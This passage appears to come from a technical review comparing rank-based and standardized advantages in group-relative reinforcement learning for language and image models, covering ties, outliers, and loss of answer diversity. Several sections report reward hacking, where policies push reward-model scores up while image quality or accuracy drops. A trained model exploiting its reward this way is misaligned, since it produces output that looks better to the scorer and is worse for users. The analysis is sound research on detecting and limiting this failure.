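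GOPO earned higher training and validation rewards than GRPO throughout, and reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps. Both rewards come from the reward model that GOPO was trained against, so the gains could still reflect reward hacking. As a separate check, GPT-5 compared responses from the two policies on five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the majority decided the winner. The table shows how often GOPO won after equal numbers of steps, with a sampling temperature of 0.5.

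| Policy | Summaries, average over training | Summaries, last checkpoint | Chat, average over training | Chat, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 55% | 58% | 51% | 50% |
| 4 billion | 53% | 54% | 53% | 52% |
| 8 billion | 57% | 54% | 53% | 56% |

GOPO did slightly better than GRPO on average in all six runs, though the two were level at the smallest model's last chat checkpoint. On IFEval, a test with checkable instructions such as avoiding commas, the smallest model's best GOPO checkpoint scored higher than its best GRPO checkpoint and came earlier in training.

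Part of this lead may come from larger updates. Choi and colleagues show that the average squared advantage is 1 under GRPO and

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

under GOPO. If the responses' gradients vary independently around their means, the random part of the update grows by the same factor in squared norm. The factor is 4 for groups of two, 1.71 for groups of eight, and 4/3 for very large groups. It comes from the choice of 2 as the top advantage. Evenly spaced ranks with a standard deviation of 1 would run from −1.53 to 1.53 in a group of eight, and GOPO multiplies them by 1.31. This also makes the KL penalty weaker relative to the reward.

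In the summarization runs, GOPO's KL divergence from the reference model grew faster than GRPO's, as Choi and colleagues expected from the larger gradients. When GOPO matched GRPO's best validation reward, it won 50% to 53% of comparisons with the final GRPO policy, which is consistent with GOPO moving faster along a similar path. Faster movement may not be the whole explanation, because an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales gradients, would cancel much of a constant increase in their size. A GRPO run with a larger step size, or a comparison at equal KL divergence, would show whether using ranks adds anything beyond speed.

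In *G3PO*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) provide an outside comparison of GOPO and GRPO on mathematics, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and groups of eight. With a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, GOPO averaged 37.1% accuracy over seven benchmarks and GRPO averaged 36.4%. With a verifier, GOPO scored 36.0% and GRPO 37.4%. They ran each method once, so differences this small could be chance, but the pattern fits the idea that ranks suit learned rewards better than right-or-wrong ones.

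Ranking causes a problem when a verifier gives the rewards, because most responses are tied and Choi and colleagues give no rule for ties. If three of eight responses are correct and the algorithm orders equal rewards arbitrarily, one of the wrong responses gets an advantage of +0.29. If all eight are correct, their advantages still range from −2 to 2. Ranking selection in genetic algorithms has the same weakness. Pronesti and colleagues fix it by giving tied responses their average rank, and Information-Geometric Optimization does the same with its weights. This helps only with exact ties, which a learned reward model almost never produces.

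### Outliers and near ties pull in opposite directions

A strict ranking always spreads a group over the full range. This limits the effect of a single absurd score on the other responses, but it can magnify near ties even more than standardization does. In the example below, seven poor responses score between 0.500 and 0.512, and one good response scores 2.

| Signal | Good response | Best poor response | Worst poor response |
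|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred | 1.31 | −0.18 | −0.19 |
| Standardized | 2.65 | −0.37 | −0.39 |
| GOPO | 2.00 | 1.43 | −2.00 |
| Expected win rate minus ½ | 0.32 | −0.04 | −0.05 |

Standardization treats the seven poor responses as equally bad, while GOPO strongly reinforces one of them because it scored 0.002 higher than the next. GOPO's behaviour is better if the score of 2 is a mistake and the small differences are real, but much worse if the score is right and the small differences are noise. The order alone isn't enough to tell which is the case.

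The last row shows a compromise that none of the methods in this section uses. It replaces each win or loss with the probability of winning under the Bradley–Terry formula, so a lead of 0.002 counts as a 50.05% chance of winning instead of a certain win. Even a very large false score can't raise this signal above 0.5, and it doesn't erase the differences between the other responses. This compromise needs a reward model whose score gaps are roughly calibrated, and dividing by the group's standard deviation afterwards would magnify near ties again.

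### The "illusory advantage" in image generation

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, with reward models that score one image at a time. Images made from the same prompt often got almost identical scores, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turned the small differences into full-sized advantages. Wang and colleagues call this the illusory advantage.

In both of the paper's main examples, the reward kept rising while the images got worse. With the reward model UnifiedReward, images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. With HPSv2, they became heavily oversaturated, and quality collapsed around step 160. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered, which fits the explanation, although the two reward models differ in other ways.

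Pref-GRPO uses a reward model that picks the better of two images. An image's reward is its win rate against the other images in its group, and GRPO then standardizes these win rates as usual. The table compares accuracy on three tests of whether images match their prompts. Wang and colleagues designed UniGenBench themselves, and a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the results.

| Training | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench |
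|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 | 48.2 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 | 46.8 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 50.2 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | Not reported |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 70.5 | 51.9 |

The row with win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores uses the same scores as the row above it and changes only how they are converted into rewards, which separates the effect of ranking from that of the comparison model. On UniGenBench, the change to win rates accounts for 0.7 of Pref-GRPO's 5.8-point lead over training on scores, and on GenEval for about 0.9 of 3.3 points. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore comes from the better comparison model.

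Ranking seems to matter more for reward hacking. Wang and colleagues report that switching from UnifiedReward's scores to win rates by itself greatly reduced the dark style. They attribute this to win rates varying more within a group than scores do, so that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies them less. But after the division, both kinds of reward have a standard deviation of 1, and nearly tied images get full-sized advantages either way.

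A more likely explanation is that ranking reduces the influence of extreme scores. In a group of eight images, one that scores far above the rest can get a standardized advantage of 2.65 from scores but only 1.53 from a strict ranking. If dark images sometimes got unusually high scores, training on win rates would have slowed the drift toward them, but it would not have stopped the drift if UnifiedReward consistently ranked darker images higher.

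Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of random errors by flipping 10% of the comparisons. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.5 to 67.9, still well above the result of training on scores. As with random errors in a verifier, this is little evidence of what happens when a comparison model always prefers outputs with the same flaw.

### Better comparisons or better use of scores

In the writing experiments of Niu and colleagues, as in the image results, switching from scores to ranks helped less than switching to a new reward model. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with two existing reward models, using the scores directly in one run and converting them to ranks in another. Ranks raised the result on WritingBench from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with the other. The new reward model, trained to order several responses at once, raised the result to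 81.3.

Comparing responses side by side can give a judge information that separate scores lack. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, tested this with one language model judging in three ways: scoring single responses, comparing all pairs, and choosing winners in repeated knockout tournaments. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, wrote long research reports using web search.

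After one pass through the data, the five methods based on single scores averaged 39.0 points on Deep Research Bench, and the best of them reached 42.8. Training on win rates from all pairs reached 46.3. After a second pass, the best method based on scores reached 50.7 and training on win rates reached 50.6. Comparisons may have sped up learning more than they improved the result.

Tournaments reached 55.1 points after the second pass, but Yang and colleagues tried ten settings and ran each only once. After the first pass, repeating the knockout tournament three times gave 52.3 points, while four times gave 46.3. More repetitions should make the ranking more accurate, so the six-point drop suggests that chance plays a large part in these results. The same judge model also graded the benchmark, which could favour whichever method best learned the judge's preferences.

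Comparisons also take more computation. Scoring a group of eight outputs takes eight evaluations, but comparing every pair takes 28. In Yang and colleagues' runs, comparing all pairs increased training time from 11 to 89 hours, and three rounds of tournaments increased it to 68. The slowdown was much smaller for Wang and colleagues, who ran their comparison model in parallel on separate hardware. Scoring took three seconds per step, and comparing took seven.

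A tournament requires fewer comparisons than pairing every response with every other. *ArenaRL* (2026) uses a knockout tournament for open-ended tasks such as travel planning, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the group size rather than its square. It sets the initial order using a reference response, generated by choosing the policy's most probable token at each step. *ArenaFlow* (2026) builds on this approach, converting the final ranks into evenly spaced rewards and then standardizing them.

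### Combining ranks with a verifier

When a verifier is available, ranks can distinguish between responses that it marks the same. Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), the method of Niu and colleagues, adds a small bonus for rank to the verifier's reward $v_i$:

$$r_i=v_i+\tau\tanh\!\Big(\frac{G}{\rho_i}-1\Big),\qquad \tau=0.1.$$

Correct responses always rank above wrong ones, and much shorter correct responses rank above longer ones. A reward model determines the rest of the order. The bonus for rank is at most 0.1, so no wrong response can get a higher reward than a correct one. The bonus levels off near the top, so the best two responses in a group of eight get almost identical bonuses. A "pure" version drops the verifier's reward and bases the reward only on rank, from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst.

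Niu and colleagues trained two reasoning models on mathematics and logic problems, with these average accuracies:

| Model and task | GRPO | RLRR with verifier reward | RLRR, rank only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics | 53.4% | 55.4% | 55.5% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, logic | 12.5% | 24.8% | 18.8% |
| 8 billion parameters, mathematics | 62.9% | 65.9% | 64.1% |
| 8 billion parameters, logic | 54.3% | 64.8% | 61.9% |

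Ranking within a group can penalize a correct response for being worse than other correct ones. RLRR prevents this by keeping a correct response's advantage from falling below −0.001 and a wrong response's from rising above +0.001. In groups of eight with the settings above, the version with the verifier's reward needs these limits only when the responses are all correct or all wrong, because in every other group correct responses already score above the mean and wrong ones below it.

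When every response in a group is correct, the limits leave the upper half with positive advantages and the rest with almost none, so training makes the sampled responses more likely overall. It makes them less likely when every response is wrong. These groups would give no training signal under GRPO, but here they give an *absolute* one, even though the method is named and argued for in terms of relative rewards.

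This could explain why Niu and colleagues got most of their gain over GRPO without any information about which correct response was better. When they replaced the reward model's order with a random one, while still ranking correct responses above wrong ones, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 37.5%, compared with 38.0% with the reward model's order and 36.3% with GRPO. In the PAPO experiment described earlier, random grades among correct responses made the policy worse, but those grades pushed some correct responses down as hard as they pushed others up.

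RLRR's lead over GRPO on mathematics also disappeared when groups grew to 16 responses. The lead was 0.4 points with groups of four and 1.0 with groups of eight. Niu and colleagues attribute the disappearance to GRPO having fewer silent groups when it samples more responses, which again suggests that RLRR helps mainly by using groups that GRPO wastes.

G3PO, the method of Pronesti and colleagues, also ranks by correctness first, then uses a process reward model to order responses with the same verdict. It assigns GOPO's evenly spaced advantages to the resulting ranks. G3PO reached 42.1% on the seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.5% for the best weighted sum of the same two rewards under GRPO. But it has no limits like RLRR's, so if six of eight responses are correct, the two lowest-ranked correct ones get advantages of −0.29 and −0.86. A correct response that the verifier mistakenly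 rejects also ranks below every response it accepts.

### Teaching the reward model about ties

Another answer to near ties is to change the reward model, so that it gives equally good responses similar scores. Lian and colleagues did this for generated videos, using their annotators' pass and fail labels. They trained the reward model on 350,000 pairs of a passing and a failing video, as usual, and on 150,000 pairs in which both videos passed. For these ties, the loss is

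$$-\tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}-\tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}},$$

which is lowest when the gap $\Delta$ is zero. The ordinary loss leaves the reward model free to give some passing videos much higher scores than others because of an irrelevant feature, and the policy can then learn to produce that feature. The tie loss penalizes such differences.

Lian and colleagues then trained HunyuanVideo, a video generator, with a form of GRPO, using groups of eight videos. Human fidelity is a benchmark score for how realistic the people in the videos look, and motion quality is a score from a different reward model.

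| Reward model's training pairs | Reward model's accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass against fail | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| The same, plus ties between passes | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| The same, plus ties between fails | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.069 |

Before this training, the generator scored 0.843 for human fidelity. Adding ties between passing videos hardly changed the reward model's accuracy but clearly improved the generated videos. Adding ties between failing videos removed the benefit, probably because failures differ in severity. A slightly bent finger and a missing head both count as deformities. Lian and colleagues recommend treating two passes as a tie only if any difference in quality between them is negligible. This condition is easier to meet when judging whether a body is deformed than when judging whether an essay is good.

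Tie training makes a few passing videos less likely to stand out in a mixed group, and the highest advantages did shrink. It doesn't solve the problem when every video in a group passes. The scores are close together, but dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences. Ranking would also spread them out, in an order that the reward model was trained to treat as meaningless. Flattened scores therefore work best with an advantage that keeps the size of the gaps between them.

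### What ranks lose

A rank doesn't show how much better one response is than another. Suppose a rare response solves a user's problem, while the others differ only in wording. GOPO gives the useful response an advantage of 2 and the best-worded of the others 1.43. Much of the policy's update therefore goes toward improvements that hardly matter.

Ranks also don't indicate whether a response is good enough. Like other relative signals, they reward the best of a bad group, and they penalize the worst of several excellent answers as much as the worst of several failures. With a verifier and mean-centring, a prompt stops producing a training signal once the policy always solves it. A strict ranking still produces a full-strength signal for every prompt, and when the responses no longer differ in quality, that signal can only reflect other features.

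Pronesti and colleagues observed something like this when they trained for three times as long as usual. During the extra training, G3PO raised the process reward model's average score from 0.64 to 0.77 and the average response length from 395 to 740 tokens, while accuracy fell slightly, from 78.1% to 77.6%. With GRPO on the sum of the two rewards, the score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and the length from 410 to 981 tokens, while accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%. Ranking correctness first limited these changes, but the policy kept learning to raise its process reward score after its accuracy had stopped improving.

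This kind of failure is harder to notice when ranks are the only reward, because the average rank in a group is the same whether the policy is improving or getting worse. Yang and colleagues warn that tournament rewards can't show whether training has converged, and they relied on a separate benchmark to measure progress. A developer who trains on ranks therefore needs an absolute measure of quality to decide when to stop.

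## Loss of diversity among equally good answers

A verifier gives every correct response the same reward, so a policy that always writes the same correct solution gets as much reward as one that writes five different correct solutions equally often. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that any policy with all its probability on correct responses maximizes the expected reward, however it divides that probability among them. Trained policies usually concentrate on fewer solutions anyway, and since the reward doesn't favor this, the cause must be in how the updates work.

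### Measuring diversity

The entropy of a policy, $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of response $i$, is zero if the policy always gives the same response and $\ln m$ if it chooses among $m$ equally likely responses. There are too many possible texts to sum over, so researchers usually average the entropy of the next-token distribution. This average can stay high when the policy varies only its wording. It also counts variety among wrong answers, which is of little use.

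Other measures use only correct responses. For each correct solution, Lochab and colleagues calculate the share of equations that don't appear in the other correct solutions to the same problem.

The most common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. For a prompt with success probability $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. To estimate it, researchers draw $n\ge k$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

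$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Pass@k depends only on $p$, so a policy that loses four of its five solutions to a problem keeps the same pass@k on it if $p$ stays the same. Pass@k falls only if the policy gets worse at some problems, which can happen when it narrows to one strategy for every problem. Suppose strategy A solves 60% of the problems, strategy B solves the other 40%, and the policy picks each strategy half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@8 is 99.6%. If it switches entirely to A, both become 60%.

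### Two predictions for the same algorithm

What GRPO does to two correct answers $a$ and $b$ depends on which flow describes the training. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use the replicator flow of the natural gradient, so the ratio $p_a/p_b$ stays constant on average and only sampling noise moves it. Rad and colleagues use the ordinary gradient, under which two answers with the same advantage $A$ move apart:

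$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}=\eta A\,(p_a-p_b).$$

The policy samples the correct answer with the highest initial probability most often, and therefore reinforces it most often, until it has displaced all the others.

Suppose a policy gives the correct answers $a$ and $b$ with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, and a wrong answer with probability 0.1. The mean reward is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so a correct answer has a standardized advantage of 0.1/0.3, or ⅓. The log-ratio of $a$ to $b$ grows at $\eta\times\tfrac13\times0.3=0.1\eta$ when the advantage is divided by the standard deviation, and at $0.03\eta$ with mean-centring alone.

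Rad and colleagues show that under the ordinary gradient wrong answers, unlike correct ones, become equally likely. The policy samples the most common mistake most often, so training penalizes that mistake most often. The resulting variety among wrong answers can keep a measure such as entropy from revealing a loss of variety among correct ones.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also analyze STaR and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). In STaR, the model generates answers and trains on the correct ones. They find that the most common correct answer displaces the others, with the log-ratio of two correct answers' probabilities growing at the rate $(p_a-p_b)/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the total probability of a correct answer. DPO trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. They find that it makes correct answers equally likely, because it reinforces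 an answer less when that answer is already likely. However, the standard DPO loss measures each probability relative to the reference model, so it should instead make the correct answers' probabilities grow by the same factor, which restores the reference model's proportions.

The contrast between STaR and GRPO depends on scoring the two methods differently. Only the score for STaR includes how often the policy samples each answer. The table applies each flow to both methods, using the example above.

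| Method | Calculation | Growth rate of $\ln(p_a/p_b)$, in units of $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's score | 0.33 |
| STaR | Ordinary gradient | 0.033 |
| STaR | Natural gradient | 0 |
| GRPO, mean-centring only | Ordinary gradient | 0.03 |
| GRPO, mean-centring only | Natural gradient | 0 |

STaR and mean-centred GRPO behave almost identically here when both use the ordinary gradient. The rate is $\eta(p_a-p_b)(1-\rho)/\rho$ for STaR and $\eta(p_a-p_b)(1-\rho)$ for GRPO, and both go to zero as the policy stops making mistakes.

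Neither flow describes a language model exactly, because its parameters each affect many responses. Lochab and colleagues used GRPO to train a small softmax policy with three correct outputs, and the output that started with the highest probability won. This confirms the ordinary flow when each output has its own logit, but doesn't show that it applies to language models. Rad and colleagues did use a language model, but their experiments tested verifier noise, not which correct answers survive. Repeated runs from the same starting model would help, because the same answer winning each time would suggest the ordinary flow, while a winner that varied between runs would suggest drift.

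### What sampling noise does

In the Wright–Fisher model of population genetics, each member of a new generation copies a random member of the old one. In a population of $N$ members, a type's share $p$ stays the same on average, but varies by chance with variance $p(1-p)/N$ per generation. Eventually one type fills the population, as in the genetic algorithms with equal fitness.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar add this noise to the replicator equation, with the number of samples per update in place of $N$. Rad and colleagues use the same form and include the step size. If all $G$ responses are correct and each gets a raw reward of 1, a natural-gradient step changes the share of answer $i$ by a random amount with mean zero and variance

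$$\frac{\eta^2\,p_i(1-p_i)}{G}.$$

The chance that two samples give different answers then shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta^2/G$ per step on average. With groups of eight and a step size of 0.01, halving it takes about 55,000 steps on the same prompt. Doubling the group size doubles this time, and halving the step size quadruples it. Training runs visit each prompt far fewer times, so separate drift on each prompt would explain little of the loss of diversity at this step size. Drift could matter more if the effective steps are larger or if random changes in one prompt's answers carry over to others.

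Raw rewards keep reinforcing whichever answers the policy happens to sample, even after it answers a prompt correctly every time. A group baseline eliminates this drift, because a group of responses that are all correct produces no learning signal. A critic that correctly predicts a reward of 1 also prevents it. While the policy still gets some responses to the prompt wrong, drift affects relative signals too.

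Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar simulated a policy with 12 possible responses, eight of them correct and grouped into three strategies. They ran each method for 5,000 steps with five random seeds. STaR settled on one answer almost immediately, while DPO spread its probability over the correct strategies. With 16 samples per step, GRPO took a median of about 4,700 steps to settle on one answer, and with 64 it had not done so by step 5,000. Drift predicts this dependence on sample size. But the formula they give for the GRPO update contains no sampled quantity, so the noise must have entered the simulation through something the formula omits. Their step-by-step version of STaR imitates one correct answer at a time, which adds a lot of noise and could itself explain a fast collapse.

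Lochab and colleagues found that chance can also determine which output dominates under the ordinary gradient. When their three correct outputs started out equally likely, GRPO still concentrated on one of them, because sampling gave it a small lead that the updates then amplified. They compare this to a Pólya urn, in which each drawn ball goes back with another of the same colour. In the standard urn, however, the expected shares never change and every colour keeps a positive share in the limit, so the urn resembles neutral drift with shrinking steps more than a winner-takes-all process.

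*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes two biases in a theoretical model of training that rewards only the correct responses found in an initial sample. Selection bias arises because that sample is more likely to include correct responses that already have a high probability. Reinforcement bias arises because each correct response gains probability in proportion to what it already had. These proportional gains leave the ratios between correct responses unchanged, so only selection bias narrows the policy in this model. Online training weakens selection bias because it draws new samples at every step, which gives responses missed earlier another chance.

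### How much normalization contributes

For a single prompt with right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the rewards' standard deviation makes the policy lose diversity faster but doesn't change how diverse it is at a given accuracy. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the standard deviation divides both the rate at which probability concentrates among the correct answers and the rate at which errors disappear, so it cancels in their ratio.

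In the example, with one wrong answer, the ratio of $a$ to $b$ rises from 2:1 to about 4:1 as the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and to about 10:1 when the error rate reaches 0.1%. The division doesn't change the ratio at a given error rate, but the error rate takes about nine units of time to reach 1% with the division and 58 without it. Two runs with the same number of steps can therefore differ in diversity only because one has learned more.

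This holds for the average path in very large groups. Dividing by $\sigma$ also increases drift. It multiplies each update by $1/\sigma$, which speeds up progress by the same factor but increases the variance of the random changes by a factor of $1/\sigma^2$. At a success rate of 90%, that means 3.3 times as much drift for the same progress. A smaller step size would compensate on one prompt, but no single step size would compensate on every prompt, because $\sigma$ differs between them.

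The division also gives more weight to prompts that the policy already solves most of the time. Accuracy has little room to improve on these prompts, but correct answers can still displace one another. Lochab and colleagues cite work by Plyusov and colleagues showing that easy prompts concentrate the probability of correct answers most strongly. The division would therefore reduce diversity across a whole training set, even though it doesn't change the average path on any one prompt.

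Absolute signals also narrow the policy. A baseline doesn't change the average update, so under the ordinary gradient raw rewards favor common correct answers over rarer ones, as relative rewards do. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of signal on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained for 20 passes over the MATH training set with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. REINFORCE used raw rewards of +1 and −1, and GRPO normalized them within the group.

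| Test | Attempts | Before training | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1 | 64.5% | 75.5% | 77.5% |
| MATH-500 | 16 | 90.8% | 87.9% | 88.3% |
| MATH-500 | 256 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 7.4% | 10.4% | 10.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 16 | 26.4% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 46.7% |

Both methods raised pass@1 and lowered pass@256. REINFORCE lost slightly more on MATH-500 and GRPO lost more on AIME, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the scores in the last row correspond to 16, 15 and 14 solved problems. On two other benchmarks, REINFORCE lost 9.8 and 8.5 points of pass@256. The decline therefore doesn't require group normalization.

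A direct test of the division would remove it, change nothing else, and compare diversity at equal accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) comes close to meeting the first two conditions. It changed GRPO's normalization incrementally on a model with 1 billion parameters, using two random seeds and 80 training steps. The differences in accuracy were about as large as those between seeds, and the comparison didn't include diversity.

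### Pass@k before and after training

Other measurements show a similar pattern. *What Broke & Why* reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and its pass@4 to pass@16 by about 4.8, but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. Gai and colleagues saw a decline only with many more samples. Their GRPO-trained model scored 9.5 points higher than the original model with one attempt and 0.7 higher with 2,048, but 3.8 lower with 8,192. With thousands of attempts, a wrong method can reach the right answer by luck, so results at that scale are weaker evidence of what a model can reliably solve.

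Measures of variety among correct solutions fall too. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compares a Qwen2.5 model before and after GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks. The model's equation-based diversity score fell on all six. It fell from 0.59 to 0.38 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, but only from 0.48 to 0.44 on the competition problems of OlympiadBench. This fits the idea that policies lose the most variety on easy problems, although the benchmarks differ in other ways.

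*What Broke & Why* concludes that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve but lets it solve essentially no new ones. Chen and colleagues dispute this reading of pass@k. They followed problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, and a noticeable share became solvable during training. A larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved, so the total number solved fell. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since a problem with a success rate of 0.1% has only a 23% chance of being solved at least once in 256 attempts.

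This happens, they argue, because most updates can't improve pass@256. Raising the success rate $p$ of a problem by a small amount raises its pass@k by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times that amount, which is practically zero for $k=256$ once $p$ reaches ⅛. Most updates come from problems with at least one correct response among eight. These updates make the policy more reliable on those problems but can still reduce the diversity of its responses to others.

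Chen and colleagues tested this by training only on problems where all eight responses were wrong. Every response to these problems gets a reward of −1, so the update makes the sampled mistakes less likely. GRPO can't make this update, because it compares rewards within a group and these are all equal. Pass@256 rose above the original model's on both benchmarks, whereas training only on problems with more successes could lower it. The absolute signal helps to broaden what the policy can solve here, but only because training leaves out the problems the policy has already solved.

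### Stopping earlier

Much of the loss comes late in training, when accuracy is barely improving. In Chen and colleagues' standard run, pass@1 averaged over two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also tested early stopping on a version of REINFORCE that gives more weight to failures. On OlympiadBench, stopping after five passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 from 73.7% to 77.4%, close to the original model's 78.5%, but lowered pass@1 from 38.5% to 36.3%. Early stopping takes no extra work to implement, so any method meant to preserve diversity should have to outperform it.

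Their own method, which gives most weight to problems with few or no successes, matched or exceeded the original model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. Its pass@1 on MATH-500 was 75.6%, compared with 77.5% for GRPO.

### The KL penalty

In theory, a KL penalty prevents this loss, because the optimal policy for the penalized objective keeps two correct answers in the same ratio as in the reference model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that this policy can't collapse, because every response keeps a positive probability. But that probability can be so small that the response is almost never sampled, and the penalty also preserves any imbalance in the reference model.

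A language model may not be able to reach this ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when it can't, a small $\beta$ favours collapse, because learning to write one correct response is much easier than reproducing the whole distribution of correct ones.

Suppose the reference model is right half the time and divides this half equally among ten answers. With $\beta=0.04$, a policy that keeps all ten and never makes a mistake has an objective value of 0.97. A policy that always gives the same correct answer has a value of 0.88. If the model can't keep all ten answers without being wrong at least 11% of the time, always giving the same correct answer has the higher value. A larger $\beta$ penalizes collapse more, but it also keeps the policy closer to the reference model, including its mistakes.

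*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related objection that the penalty only opposes the pressure toward collapse and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's probability, which cancels the advantage common answers get from being sampled more often. The policy then gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward, so equally good answers become equally likely.

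There is less evidence from training. Chen et al. and Lochab et al. both trained without a penalty, so the declines they report don't show that the penalty fails. Gai et al. varied the penalty's strength on Countdown, and their method for preserving diversity stayed about 3.2% ahead of GRPO across the settings. This suggests that tuning the penalty doesn't replace a method aimed at correct answers.

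### Entropy bonuses and differential smoothing

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability over more answers, including wrong ones. Gai and colleagues found that the bonus's usefulness depends on how many different correct answers a task has.

| Task | Average number of distinct correct answers | Effect of an entropy bonus on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
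| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

Four tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but the order makes sense, because more randomness produces more mistakes and helps only if there are many correct answers to find.

Lochab and colleagues found that adding an entropy bonus to GRPO raised average pass@64 on mathematics by 0.2, 2.1 and 0.6 points on three models. However, equation diversity among correct solutions, which the bonus was supposed to protect, fell from 0.182 to 0.154.

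Their own method gives a larger share of the group's positive advantage to correct responses to which the policy assigns low probability. It raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO and raised equation diversity to 0.215. Pass@1 fell by 2.0 points on the smallest model and hardly changed on the other two.

Differential smoothing, the method of Gai and colleagues, treats correct and wrong responses differently:

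$$A_i'=\begin{cases}A_i-\gamma_p\ln\pi(y_i\mid x) & \text{if the response is correct,}\\ A_i+\gamma_n\ln\pi(y_i\mid x) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so unlikely correct responses get a larger bonus and unlikely wrong ones get a larger penalty. This encourages variety only among correct responses. Because the bonus depends on each response's probability, it differs between correct responses even when every response in the group is correct.

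On five mathematics benchmarks, differential smoothing raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points over GRPO and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7. In a comparison with up to 8,192 attempts, it was 1.6 points ahead of the original model at the same number of attempts where GRPO was 3.8 behind. Differential smoothing also had a higher pass@1 than GRPO, so the gain in diversity didn't come from learning less. However, the method measures how unlikely the text is, so an unusual wording of a familiar solution can earn the same bonus as a new idea.

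### Asymmetric clipping and EVOL-RL

Clipping can also favour common answers. With a threshold of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 only to 0.012, but from 0.8 to 0.96. Asymmetric clipping, which *DAPO* also uses, raises only the upper threshold, so that the probabilities of rare tokens can rise faster.

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested it together with an entropy bonus and a reward for novelty in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*. Their method, EVOL-RL, trains without a verifier and treats the most common answer in each group as correct. Among both the majority and the minority responses, those whose reasoning differs more from the others get a higher reward. An earlier method, TTRL, uses the majority vote alone. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 2024 AIME problems with each method. TTRL lowered pass@16 on the 2025 problems from 30.0% to 18.5%,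 while EVOL-RL raised it to 42.0%.

The next table shows pass@16 on AIME 2025 after removing parts of EVOL-RL.

| Version | Trained on MATH-500 | Trained on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.9% | 42.0% |
| Without asymmetric clipping | 31.3% | 31.1% |
| Without the entropy bonus | 34.3% | 27.8% |
| Without both | 37.4% | 32.2% |
| Without the novelty reward | 34.8% | 37.4% |

Removing either asymmetric clipping or the entropy bonus hurt performance more than removing both, so in this setting each helped only when combined with the other. One possible reason is that the entropy bonus produces rare responses that the policy can learn from only with a higher clipping threshold. With 30 test problems, some of these differences could be due to chance.

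Majority voting is also harsher than training with a verifier, because it penalizes every correct response when the majority is wrong. Among prompts with a wrong majority, the share with at least one correct response fell from 45.1% to 38.3% between steps 40 and 105 under TTRL, but rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL. Preserving variety here retains correct answers that could later become the majority.

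Zhou, Liang and colleagues also added all three parts to GRPO with a verifier. Compared with standard GRPO, pass@16 rose by 12.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9.0 on AIME 2025, and pass@1 rose by 8.5 and 7.1 points respectively. These large gains show that accuracy and coverage can improve together when a verifier rewards every correct answer.

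## Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

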